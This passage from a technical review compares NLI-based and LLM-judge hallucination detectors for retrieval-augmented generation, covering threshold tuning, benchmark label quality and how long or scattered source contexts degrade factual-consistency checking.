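| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 72.6 | 73.8 | 1.2 |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 0.4 |

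SummaC-Conv beats the zero-shot version of SummaC when both use tuned thresholds, but without tuning it loses by almost six points. Its score is a learned weighted sum, and nothing in its training makes 0.5 the natural cutoff on new data. On one dataset, FactCheck-GPT, tuning raised its accuracy from 53.4% to 74.3%. The method's ranking was sound but the cutoff was wrong, so a developer who saw only the untuned figure would have mistakenly concluded that the method barely works.

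Tuning the threshold can also lower a detector's score. After tuning, DAE, an older checker, fell from 69.5% to 63.2% on summaries of council meetings, and AlignScore lost 1.8 points on one set of news summaries. So a threshold does not always transfer, even from the validation half of a dataset to its test half. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which ranks models on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, leaves thresholds untuned but recommends exploring tuning in practice. It adds that the strongest language models gain little from tuning.

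### Checkers trained for the task

AlignScore and MiniCheck keep the basic design of an NLI detector, which takes a document followed by a claim, but change the training data. AlignScore is a 355-million-parameter RoBERTa model trained on 4.7 million examples from several tasks. MiniCheck argues that existing NLI data rarely requires a model to check several facts at once or combine evidence from different sentences, and uses GPT-4 to help create 14,000 examples that do.

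One of their two methods starts from a claim. A language model splits the claim into atomic facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that together support it but do not support it alone. GPT-4 then writes a document containing all these sentences, and other documents that each omit one. If the fact no longer follows from a shortened document, the claim and that document become an unsupported example. The other method starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarises part of it in one sentence, and the team removes the sentences of that part one at a time to see which facts lose their support. Both methods pair the same claim with documents that support it and documents that do not, much as VitaminC does. When three of the researchers checked 80 of these examples by hand, about 79% of the automatic labels were right.

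Adding the 14,000 examples to AlignScore's training raised its accuracy by 2.3 points. The best MiniCheck model, a Flan-T5 with 770 million parameters that also trained on 21,000 ANLI examples, reached 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3% in 2024. Trained on the ANLI examples alone, it scored 59.9%. The new data therefore added almost 15 points at a threshold of 0.5, but only 6 points when both versions had tuned thresholds. More than half of the gain came from scores that better suited the 0.5 threshold. This still helps an operator without labelled data, but one who has such data could get much of the same benefit by moving the threshold.

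MiniCheck merges neutral and contradiction into one label because contradictions are rare in LLM-AggreFact. The benchmark therefore offers little evidence about contradiction thresholds. A high score on it mainly shows that a checker recognises missing support.

The leaderboard has since added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, and ranks checkers by their unweighted average balanced accuracy across all eleven. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger model from Bespoke Labs, took first place in 2024. *ThinknCheck* (April 2026) reported 78.1% for a one-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, compared with 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B, 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 75.9% for GPT-4o. Without the written reasoning, the small model scored 57.5%. *GauntletScore* (November 2026) describes another checker that matches the best published ones. The top scores have thus risen only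 slightly in two years.

A detector that scores well on LLM-AggreFact can do poorly on other benchmarks. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, ThinknCheck's model scored 64.7%, while MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. It is unclear whether MiniCheck-7B's scores separated supported claims from unsupported ones poorly or only its threshold was wrong for this dataset.

### Swapped answers, requested errors and natural errors

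*The Semantic Illusion* (December 2025) compares false-alarm rates on different kinds of error. Its detector averages three scores: the NLI score described earlier, which depends on the least supported sentence; the embedding distance between the answer and the closest document; and the share of words in the answer with nothing similar in the documents. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the detector should miss only 5% of unsupported answers.

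| Dataset | Origin of the unsupported answers | Caught | Supported answers flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | right answers to other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on request | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | six language models, unprompted | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3, unprompted | 96.5% | 50% |

The detector stayed close to its target miss rate in every test, but it was useful only on the swapped answers. These are easy to spot because they usually have little to do with the document.

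The paper counts HaluEval among its "real" hallucinations, which is questionable because ChatGPT was instructed to write those errors, as *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. Only its RAGTruth and WikiBio samples contain errors that models made without being told to, and both are small. The RAGTruth figure comes from 65 supported answers and has a 95% interval of 77% to 94.5%. In WikiBio, 92% of the 238 texts contain errors, which leaves about 19 supported ones. The paper also argues that better-trained models make errors that are harder to detect, on the grounds that GPT-3's were easier to find than ChatGPT's. Its RAGTruth results don't show this, since the false-alarm rate was 86% to 89% for OpenAI's models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

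The paper's results are weaker evidence against NLI than against embeddings. It tested the three scores separately only on HaluEval, where NLI and embedding distance each flagged every supported answer and word matching flagged 98%. It concludes that all three measure similarity of meaning and so cannot detect factual errors, but an NLI model can be trained on pairs in which a very similar text is still wrong, such as the Prius sales figures in VitaminC. The paper used BART-large-MNLI, which had no such training. The paper's NLI formula also leaves out the question, so correct answers of one or two words probably scored low.

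Faujdar and Kadvani got much better results from NLI on the same benchmark, using better training data and including the question in the premise. Their embedding results agree with *The Semantic Illusion*. If they had treated similarity to the source as a sign that an answer is correct, as that paper does, their AUC of 0.736 would have been 0.264, which is worse than guessing. On HaluEval's questions, hallucinated answers therefore tend to be more similar to the source than correct answers are. NLI does better than guessing on these questions but is often wrong.

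The target of catching 95% of unsupported answers also makes a moderately accurate detector look very poor. If the scores of supported and unsupported answers followed normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.795 would have to flag about 68% of the supported answers to reach that target.

*The Semantic Illusion* compares its detector with an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which read the document and the answer and labelled the answer "faithful" or "hallucination". The judge flagged only 7% of supported answers (95% interval 3.4% to 13.7%), but it caught 67% of unsupported ones, not 95%. Faujdar and Kadvani's NLI detector caught 62.5% with about 10% false alarms. The two results come from different samples of HaluEval, and the judge's sample had only 200 answers, so the gap may be small. On the same bell-curve assumption, the judge would flag about 39% of supported answers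 if it had to catch 95% of unsupported ones. The judge is probably the better detector, but comparing 7% with 100% greatly exaggerates its lead.

### A trained ensemble and its shortcuts

*The Semantic Illusion* also used two NLI models to imitate HALT-RAG, Goswami and Kurra's system. The imitation caught 93% of HaluEval's unsupported answers but also flagged 57% of the supported ones. Goswami and Kurra report far better results on HaluEval's questions, with a precision of 0.984 and a recall of 0.974, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%.

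HALT-RAG combines NLI probabilities with other features. It splits the texts into windows of 320 tokens (words or parts of words), runs both NLI models on them and keeps the highest and mean probabilities. It adds the texts' lengths, the ratio between them and two measures of word overlap. A simple classifier trained on HaluEval's labels weights all of these features. Since length and overlap alone separate many of HaluEval's right and wrong answers, the classifier may have reached its near-perfect score on questions without relying much on entailment. Goswami and Kurra attribute the score to short, self-contained texts, but they tested the effect of removing each group of features only on summaries, so the cause of the score on questions remains unknown.

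The NLI features clearly mattered on summaries. Removing the entailment probabilities lowered F1 by 4.5 points, removing the contradiction probabilities lowered it by 2.1, and removing lengths and overlap lowered it by 1.3. Goswami and Kurra suggest that entailment may matter more because HaluEval contains more unsupported additions than outright contradictions.

F1 was 0.776 on summaries and 0.739 on dialogue. The reported calibration errors are very low, between 0.005 and 0.013, but Goswami and Kurra measured them on the same predictions they used to fit the calibration, so the errors would probably be higher on new answers. Declining to judge the least certain tenth of answers raised precision on questions from 0.984 to 0.998. The team tested only on HaluEval, whose sources are clean and relevant, so these figures don't show how the three thresholds would perform on another dataset.

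### Scientific claims at SciHal 2025

In SciHal, a 2025 public contest, NLI models with task-specific training beat prompted language models. The organisers took 4,592 claims from answers that Elsevier's research assistant had given to 488 questions, and had a language model alter 65% of them to get enough errors (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*). Each claim came with up to 20 abstracts, and teams had to label it as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable.

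Schopf, Vladika and colleagues won the three-label task with the system described in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (2025). They started with a DeBERTa model and two versions of ModernBERT, a newer encoder, all already trained on large NLI datasets. They fine-tuned these models on the contest's claims and combined their predictions by voting. The combined system reached a weighted F1 (the average F1 of the three labels, weighted by their frequency) of 0.60 on the public leaderboard and 0.62 in the final ranking. In the team's own comparison, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.49 and GPT-4o 0.43, both without training on the contest's data.

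The test favoured the trained models in two ways. It contained only claims on which an LLM-based detector and the first expert had disagreed, which left out claims that such detectors find easy. Schopf and colleagues also found nearly identical cases with different labels, especially where a claim added information, which annotators sometimes marked as a contradiction and sometimes as unverifiable. A trained model can learn the annotators' habits, while a prompted one follows the written definitions. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to split each claim into parts lowered its score to 0.44, because it then rejected claims over small unsupported details that annotators had let pass. The stricter verdicts could be better for an operator who wants to find such details.

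Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025), in *From RAG to Reality*, trained a similar DeBERTa model and came fourth on the public leaderboard. The model's weighted F1 was 0.75 on 360 claims held back from the training data, which included easier cases, but only 0.58 on the contest's test set. Even after training on this kind of data, it accepted 33% of the unverifiable claims among the 360 as entailed (29 of 89), compared with 12% of the contradicted claims (17 of 137).

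The team also tried feeding NLI probabilities and embedding similarity into a separate classifier, roughly as HALT-RAG does. This scored 0.34, or 0.51 with embeddings adapted to the task, so training the NLI model directly worked better. Both teams benefited from a flaw in the data, which Li, Palfi and colleagues acknowledge. The organisers split the data by claim rather than by question, so the models had seen every test question during training.

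### Frontier models and the limits of the labels

The language models at SciHal are now old, and newer comparisons use stronger judges. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares OpenAI's Astra with Jev, a verifier that picks a verdict from a fixed list instead of writing text, on 45 claims from each of LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets. Balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets, was 73.3% for Jev, 73.8% for Astra at a low setting and 74.1% at a high one. *GauntletScore* notes that the two were statistically tied but made different errors. It also mentions a cheap checker that trailed a frontier judge by about 2.9 points on faithfulness benchmarks. Jev is not a standard NLI model, so the tie does not show that a standard one would match Astra. In the 2024 MiniCheck comparison, zero-shot SummaC was 7.4 points behind GPT-4.

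Small samples make the scores for single datasets unreliable. The RAGTruth sample had only four unsupported claims, so one more miss would have lowered a checker's score by 12.5 points. Jev scored 92.7% there and Astra 87.8%. Given the number of claims in each class, these scores imply that both caught all four errors, and that Jev flagged 6 of the 41 supported claims and Astra 10.

On ExpertQA, a set of answers to expert-written questions, Astra scored 46.1%, which is below chance. That score fits only one set of counts, in which Astra caught five of the eight unsupported claims and rejected 26 of the 37 that annotators had accepted. GPT-4 and the best MiniCheck model scored only 59% on the full dataset in 2024. Many of the labels probably reflect information that is not in the document, since a frontier model is unlikely to be worse than chance at reading one. *Verify with Caution* (2025)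 cites earlier work that traced many apparent errors by automatic checkers to annotators having different information from the checkers. An annotator who knows the subject or has seen the whole web page may accept a claim that the excerpt given to the model doesn't support.

Other labels are wrong or open to dispute. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used language models to flag suspicious labels in fact-checking benchmarks, which five of the researchers then reviewed. After the review, a sample of news summaries from AggreFact-CNN went from 47 examples in each class to 62 in one and 21 in the other, with 12 set aside as ambiguous. AggreFact-XSum changed much less, from 50 in each class to 42 and 49, with 9 ambiguous. Because language models chose which labels people rechecked, mistakes that the models shared with the original annotators probably remained, and the corrections are likely to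 raise the scores of LLM judges more than those of other detectors.

Even experts who follow the same guidelines disagree. At SciHal, two experts gave the same label to only 55% of the claims in the harder half of the data, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.30, where 1 is perfect. A third expert settled the disputes, but that did not make the claims less ambiguous. On data like this, a difference of two or three points between checkers may reflect only how closely each one matches the annotators' interpretation of "supported".

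Benchmark accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a detector can rank the language models it checks. *Verify with Caution* found that detectors misjudge the overall accuracy of different systems by different amounts, so the system with the fewest flags is not necessarily the most faithful. Vectara has used its own detector, HHEM, to rank language models by hallucination rate since 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, reports that limitations in current detectors led Vectara to start a second benchmarking effort alongside that ranking.

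## Experiments on long contexts

A long context can make an NLI detector fail in four ways. The system may cut off the part that contains the evidence. The input may be longer than the model's training texts. The relevant sentence may be present but surrounded by irrelevant text. The evidence may also be spread over several places, so that no single passage entails the claim. All four can give a supported answer a low p_E, and the remedy for one can make another worse. For example, splitting a document into sentences solves the length problem but separates pieces of evidence that need to be read together.

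### Cutting the source short

Faujdar and Kadvani's detector did little better than guessing on HaluEval's summaries. They had given the model only the first 800 characters of each source, though the median source is 3,458 characters long. To test whether this limit caused the poor result, they varied it in a second experiment, refitting the threshold each time and leaving everything else unchanged.

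| Characters of source | Median tokens in the premise | AUC |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 | 85 | 0.507 |
| 800 | 168 | 0.567 |
| 1,600 | 329 | 0.629 |
| 3,200 | 629 | 0.577 |

The rise up to 1,600 characters shows how much the cut-off had hurt the results. The cut-off doesn't explain the fall at 3,200, because the model then received nearly all of a typical source. The model is configured for at most 512 tokens. DeBERTa encodes the relative positions of words, so if a developer raises the limit too far, it accepts the longer inputs without cutting them or reporting an error, but its judgements get worse.

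Faujdar and Kadvani then split each source into chunks of 800 characters and each summary into sentences. They scored every chunk-sentence pair, as in SummaC's pair matrix, and kept the highest p_E for each summary sentence. AUC rose to 0.683 when they took the mean of these values and to 0.633 when they took the minimum. The method needs about twenty times as many NLI calls, since a median source gives five chunks and a summary may have four sentences. They measured 3.9 calls a second on a laptop, so each summary would take roughly five seconds.

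The experiment split both the sources and the summaries, so part of the gain may come from splitting the summaries. The results also come from a single random sample, without confidence intervals for the gains. The score of 0.683 is still well below the 0.795 that the same model reached on questions. HaluEval's false summaries often differ from the source in one altered detail, and chunking lets the model see that detail but does not make it easy to recognise.

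### Longer than the training texts

Schuster and colleagues counted the tokens in the five datasets they used for training. The range in the table leaves out the shortest tenth and the longest tenth of the premises.

| Training set | Mean premise | Range | Mean hypothesis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SNLI | 16.9 | 9–27 | 9.5 |
| MultiNLI | 27.6 | 9–50 | 13.2 |
| VitaminC | 43.0 | 19–72 | 18.2 |
| FEVER | 48.0 | 21–82 | 12.5 |
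| ANLI | 80.0 | 53–111 | 13.3 |

The premises in their tests were far longer, averaging 530 tokens in DocNLI, 679 in SummaC's summarisation datasets and 2,409 in ContractNLI, a set of statements to check against contracts.

The model performed better on moderately long premises than these figures suggest. Schuster and colleagues tested it on whole DocNLI documents, with hypotheses of at most 20 tokens. F1 stayed high for premises several times as long as a typical training example and fell sharply only near the model's input limit of 512 tokens. The system truncated premises past that limit, so the fall reflects lost evidence as well as unfamiliar length. For premises of more than 512 tokens, F1 was 0.21 when the system scored the document as one text and 0.41 when it scored each sentence separately. Splitting removes both problems, so this 2022 result doesn't show which mattered more. The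 2026 test on HaluEval separates them better, because the model got worse as it received more of the evidence.

Long hypotheses also lowered F1, probably because they contain several claims. Splitting only the context leaves that problem in place.

Another remedy is to train on longer premises. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, describes work by Mishra and colleagues, who converted question-answering datasets into NLI pairs with long premises. A model trained on these pairs was significantly better at checking summaries. Document-length premises have since become a standard part of MiniCheck's training.

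### Relevant text among the rest

Extra text can push p_E in either direction. In SummaC's worked example, a summary with one unsupported sentence got a p_E of 0.91 when compared with the whole document. The summary's two supported sentences seem to have outweighed the unsupported one. The document has only four sentences, so its length is not the cause.

NLI models often score faithful text too low when the document is long. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, found that whole-document scores were close to 0 for most faithful summary sentences. They argue that NLI training teaches a model to use the entire premise rather than pick out the relevant part. Their whole-document method may also have lowered the scores, because it split documents that were too long for the model into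 pieces and averaged the pieces' scores. If one piece out of five fully supports a sentence and the others are neutral, the average is about 0.2 even if the model scores every piece correctly.

In 2021, Laban and colleagues tested how the size of the pieces affects balanced accuracy on their six datasets. They used one model trained on MultiNLI and another trained on both MultiNLI and VitaminC. "Conv" is SummaC-Conv, which does not apply when the document is a single piece.

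| Document pieces | Summary pieces | MultiNLI, zero-shot | MultiNLI, Conv | With VitaminC, zero-shot | With VitaminC, Conv |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4 | – | 72.1 | – |
| Whole | Sentences | 57.4 | – | 73.1 | – |
| Paragraphs | Whole | 59.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 71.2 |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Two sentences | Whole | 64.0 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 71.3 |
| Two sentences | Sentences | 71.2 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
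| Sentences | Whole | 58.7 | 61.1 | 68.4 | 69.4 |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 74.4 |

The MultiNLI model's score rose from 56.4%, not far above guessing, to 73.5%. The score of the model also trained on VitaminC barely changed when the summary was split into sentences, and its best zero-shot result, 73.1%, came with the document left whole. Laban and colleagues recommend splitting both the document and the summary into single sentences, but the table supports that advice much more strongly for the MultiNLI model.

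VitaminC's pairs of nearly identical premises probably explain the difference, by training a model to detect the one detail that decides the label. Familiarity with long texts cannot explain it, since VitaminC's premises are short. The two models may also differ in architecture, since Laban and colleagues took both from a public collection. Both models did poorly when the system compared single document sentences with a whole summary, because one sentence rarely entails a multi-sentence summary.

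Splitting long dialogues into larger chunks improved inconsistency detection. In *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested their detector, SCALE, on summaries of 52 television scripts that averaged 6,073 tokens. SCALE prompts the language model Flan-T5 to judge whether a chunk implies a summary sentence, then converts the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" into a probability. AUC rose steeply as they enlarged the chunks to 1,000 tokens. In the main comparison, the large version of SCALE reached an AUC of 0.761, against 0.509 for SummaC-Conv and 0.422 for the method of Schuster and colleagues. It was more than six times as fast as Schuster's method because it made far fewer comparisons.

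Single sentences were an especially poor choice of premise in this dataset because a line of dialogue often makes little sense without the lines before it, and a supported summary sentence had about five relevant utterances. SCALE also used a different model from its rivals, so its lead over them does not come from chunk size alone. *WiCE* (2023), which checks Wikipedia claims against the articles they cite, used a T5 model trained for the task. It also found that chunks of up to 256 tokens worked better than single sentences when the system kept the highest score.

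### The highest of many scores

Keeping the highest p_E protects a supported claim from irrelevant chunks, but it gives an unsupported claim many chances to pass. Suppose the model wrongly finds support in a fraction q of irrelevant chunks. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in m chunks is

1 − (1 − q)^m

If each chunk has a probability q = 1% of wrongly appearing to support an invented claim, and errors are independent, the probability that at least one chunk does so is 27% for 31 chunks and 63% for 100. A detector that misses one invented claim in a hundred on short contexts could therefore miss most of them on a long document, with the same model and threshold.

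When a detector uses the highest p_C, as HallDetect does, the same calculation gives the chance of a false alarm. With a longer context, an entailment detector therefore flags fewer answers and a contradiction detector flags more.

To keep the overall rate at 5%, the rate per chunk must be no higher than

1 − 0.95^(1/m)

which is 0.17% for 31 chunks and 0.05% for 100. Both thresholds must rise with the number of chunks, so a system that handles documents of very different lengths needs more than one setting. An operator could choose thresholds separately for short, medium and long documents. A fixed number of retrieved passages would also keep m constant, but the passages most similar to a claim are the ones most likely to mislead the model, so q would probably rise.

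Real errors are not independent. If the model made errors on the same few claims whatever the chunk, the overall error rate could stay close to 1% even with 100 chunks. The true rate lies between this and the rate for independent errors, and an operator can estimate it by testing the model on claims paired with documents on the same subject that do not support them.

Comparing an answer with one document sentence at a time also lowers the best entailment threshold. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023) tested three models that compared each answer sentence with every document sentence and kept the highest p_E. The thresholds with the best F1 were 0.03, 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a model that received all the documents at once. One document sentence seldom supports everything in a long answer sentence, so even supported sentences can have a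 low maximum p_E. The researchers chose these thresholds on their test data, and maximising F1 favours low values, but 0.5 would still have been a poor default for all three sentence-level models.

### Evidence in two places

Summaries often merge facts from different parts of a document. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini estimated from shared words that between 18% and 48% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, combine more than one document sentence. In at least half of these cases, the document sentences did not fit within a five-sentence window. For government reports and chemistry papers, 64% and 71% of the cases, respectively, needed a window of 15 sentences or more, so slightly larger chunks would miss most of this evidence.

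*Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) measured what happens when a model receives only half the evidence. One question in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require evidence from several paragraphs, asks which government position an actress held, but identifies her only by a film role. Answering it requires both the paragraph that identifies the actress as Shirley Temple and another that describes her career.

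Kumar combined each question with its correct answer to form a hypothesis and scored paragraphs against it with a DeBERTa model. The AUC for separating needed paragraphs from distractors was 0.664 for single paragraphs and 0.881 when both needed paragraphs formed one premise. On SQuAD, where one paragraph is enough, the same method reached 0.951. These AUCs don't measure how well the model separates supported answers from unsupported ones.

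A further test ruled out length as the cause. All the premises in it had two paragraphs.

| Premise | Mean length in words | Mean p_E |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both needed paragraphs | 148 | 0.540 |
| One needed paragraph and one distractor | 172 | 0.127 |
| Two distractors | 198 | 0.025 |

Replacing half of the evidence with a distractor reduced the score by more than three quarters. The distractor itself probably contributed little to the drop, since a needed paragraph alone had a mean p_E of 0.103 in a related test.

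Lowering the threshold does not solve this. At 0.10, the lowest threshold Kumar tried for single paragraphs, the model still rejected 84% of the paragraphs that contained the answer. Scoring every possible pair is not a full solution either. Among the pairs from five retrieved paragraphs, the correct pair scored highest only 44% of the time. The number of pairs also grows quickly, to 4,950 for 100 chunks, and each pair is another chance of false support.

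Breaking the question into steps worked better. On MuSiQue, a dataset that supplies such steps, AUC for finding the paragraph needed for a later step rose from 0.546 with the original question to 0.840 with the matching sub-question. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-questions, AUC was 0.637 if the model had seen the top retrieved paragraph and 0.533 if it had not. A hallucination detector could likewise check two claims separately, that Temple played the role and that she held the position. But the answer may not mention Temple, so the detector would have to find her name in the context before it could write either claim.

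### Scoring the selected sentences again

Schuster and colleagues use a method they call retrieve-and-rerank to combine evidence scattered across a document. The model first scores every sentence of the document against the hypothesis. The system then joins the K sentences with the highest p_E and the K sentences with the highest p_C into one premise, and runs the same model again. It does this once with the high-p_E sentences first and once with the high-p_C sentences first, and averages the results. If no sentence has a p_E or p_C above a threshold T, the system skips the second pass and returns neutral.

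On ContractNLI, whose contracts average 80 sentences, annotators had marked the first pass's top-ranked sentence as evidence in 61% of cases, compared with less than 1% for a randomly chosen sentence. The next table shows what the second pass added for a model that had not been trained on contracts.

| Method | F1, contradiction | F1, entailment | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strongest single sentence | 0.257 | 0.573 | 0.415 |
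| Second pass, K = 1 | 0.363 | 0.659 | 0.511 |
| Second pass, K = 5 | 0.404 | 0.652 | 0.528 |

Most of the gain came with K = 1, when the premise holds only the best sentence for the hypothesis and the best sentence against it, so combining scattered facts is probably not the main benefit. The second pass lets the model compare a real match with a false one, whereas the single-sentence rule takes the higher score. This partly fixes the problem with maxima. The second pass did not help on DocNLI, and it added almost nothing for a model that had trained on contracts.

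The best number of sentences also varies from claim to claim. InFusE, the method of Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini, ranks document sentences by the sum of two p_E values, one for the sentence entailing the claim and one for the claim entailing the sentence. The second value can find partial evidence, because a sentence that states half of a claim may not entail the claim, but the claim may entail it. InFusE then adds sentences to the premise one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and stops when the next one would no longer lower p_N. In the table, AUC is multiplied by 100, and "fixed selection" is the approach of Schuster and colleagues with K = 5.

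| Documents | Mean tokens | Whole document | Best single sentence | Fixed selection | InFusE | InFusE, split sentences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemistry papers | 4,612 | 50.2 | 54.4 | 50.1 | 54.1 | 59.3 |
| arXiv papers | 4,407 | 62.8 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 71.4 | 73.9 |
| Government reports | 2,008 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| Meetings | 1,139 | 37.1 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
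| Sets of news articles | 669 | 44.8 | 50.2 | 46.6 | 53.2 | 49.4 |

Splitting summary sentences into shorter statements helped most on the scientific papers, where a sentence tends to contain several facts. All methods did about equally well on government reports, probably because those summaries copy much of the reports' wording. The results for meetings and news are close to chance although these documents are much shorter than the papers, so length alone is a poor predictor of how hard a document is to check. The benchmark has only 563 summaries, so small differences between columns mean little.

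### Grouping passages before scoring

Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, collect related passages before NLI scoring. They illustrate the need with the hypothesis that CityA is the capital of CountryA. The premise "CityA is a capital city" scores 0.030, and "CityA is a city of CountryA" scores 0.117. The two premises together score 0.632.

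The system first splits the retrieved documents into segments and removes questions and opinions from the answer. An embedding model then turns each segment into a vector, and the system links segments whose vectors are no further apart than average. Next it finds the shortest path between every pair of segments and counts how many paths use each link. Links with high counts tend to connect different clusters of text. The system merges the groups at the two ends of each link, starting with the most used link, as long as the merged group has no more than 1,024 tokens.

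The NLI model checks each group against a statement of the form "The answer to [question] is: [answer]". A second model rates how relevant each group is, and these ratings, scaled to sum to 1, become weights:

S = r_1 × e_1 + … + r_K × e_K

Here e_k is the entailment score of group k and r_k is its weight. The system flags the answer if S is 0.4 or lower. A single outlier has less influence on a weighted sum than on a maximum, but irrelevant groups can pull S down if the relevance model fails to give them low weights.

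Yang and Huang built their main test from HotpotQA questions that need two documents, and used DeepSeek-V3 to write the wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on the hardest part of this test, where the wrong answers combine correct facts incorrectly. Guessing would give about 50%.

| NLI model or checker | Alone | In the full system |
|---|---:|---:|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| nli-roberta-base | 50.2% | 66.9% |
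| DeBERTa-v3-base | 54.7% | 78.3% |
| ModernBERT-large | 52.0% | 75.2% |
| AlignScore-Large | 49.9% | 70.6% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| TrueTeacher, 11 billion parameters | 81.1% | 80.2% |

Grouping accounts for much of the improvement, but without it the system with HHEM still scored 63.1%, about ten points more than HHEM alone. The relevance weights probably explain part of that difference.

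Accuracy at one threshold can also make the models look weaker on their own than they are. In one example, the highest score for a correct answer was 0.115 before grouping and 0.842 afterwards. A detector with a cutoff of 0.4 would reject that answer before grouping. If it rejects nearly everything, its accuracy will be close to 50%, even if correct answers score higher than wrong ones. AUC would have shown how much of the gain came from better ranking.

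Here too, accuracy depended on segment size, rising from 70.1% with segments of 64 tokens to 78.1% with 128 and 82.7% with 256, then levelling off. The method did badly on answers generated from data tables, with an F1 of 41.0% compared with 78.3% for HHEM alone. Yang and Huang suggest that vector similarity captures the links in a table poorly. More generally, similarity helps find evidence by matching passages on related subjects, but it does not establish that one fact follows from the others.

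### Rewording a summary without changing its meaning

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six detectors on summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. Four of the detectors were the two versions of SummaC, AlignScore and a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck. The other two, BARTScore and UniEval, do not use standard NLI models. They used GPT-4o to edit the summaries in seven ways intended to keep them faithful, including paraphrasing, simplifying, shortening and rewriting statements as equivalent negations.

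The edits changed every detector's scores. AlignScore's scores fell sharply on the legal summaries after paraphrasing, shortening or negation. MiniCheck's scores changed little except on negations, mostly in legal text, and those of the two SummaC versions changed moderately. A change in score is not always an error, because GPT-4o may have altered the meaning of some summaries. Mujahid and colleagues checked for this with an NLI model, which is a weak safeguard because some of the detectors being tested are also NLI models.

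They also varied the amount of context. For each summary sentence, the system retrieved the most similar source sentences, added neighbouring sentences on both sides and kept the highest score. The table gives the mean scores for the original legal summaries.

| Detector | No neighbours | One on each side | Two on each side |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SummaC, zero-shot | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
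| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The summaries had no human labels for faithfulness, so higher scores are not necessarily better. The larger passages may have supplied missing evidence, or they may only have created more chances of false support. In either case, the retrieval setting moves AlignScore's mean across 0.5, so a threshold chosen with one setting would not suit another. SummaC's scores probably change so little because it splits the passages into sentences again, so a neighbouring sentence helps only if it supports the claim by itself.

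On stories and legal judgments, detectors gave lower scores to claims that resembled many parts of the source. Mujahid and colleagues interpret this as a failure to check broad statements whose evidence is scattered. That fits Kumar's results, but without labels, the broad statements may also have been less faithful. On the computer science papers, several detectors showed the opposite trend, perhaps because different papers repeated the same point.

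### What a longer window solves

A model with a longer input window can process the whole document without truncation, but an early comparison on DocNLI showed that this is not enough to ensure better results. Longformer, an encoder designed for long texts, had an F1 of 0.444, while RoBERTa-large, which was limited to 512 tokens, had 0.613. The Longformer model was a smaller version, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the window.

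In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) extended the context length of a ModernBERT-type encoder from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Their detector labels each token of the answer as supported or hallucinated instead of returning the three NLI probabilities, but like an NLI model, it has to find the evidence in the context. They tested it on 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports that averaged 17,500 tokens. A language model had inserted errors into half of the answers.

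| Measure | 8,000-token model | 32,000-token model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inputs cut short | 95% | 0% |
| Recall | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| F1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the low recall of the model with the shorter window to missing evidence. This is surprising, because a detector that cannot find support should flag too many answers, not too few. The answer comes last in the input, so cutting off the end could have removed it too. The longer window clearly helped, but its advantage may be smaller over a system that cuts only the context and keeps the answer.

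The longer model still missed almost half of the errors. Its F1 and recall imply a precision of about 0.46, so more than half of its flags were wrong. These figures probably count tokens rather than whole answers, since flagging every answer would have given a precision of 0.5. On the short documents of RAGTruth, F1 for whole answers was 77.0%, compared with 79.2% for an existing 8,000-token detector. F1 for tokens fell from 0.616 to 0.534, a loss that an operator would notice when trying to highlight the exact words at fault.

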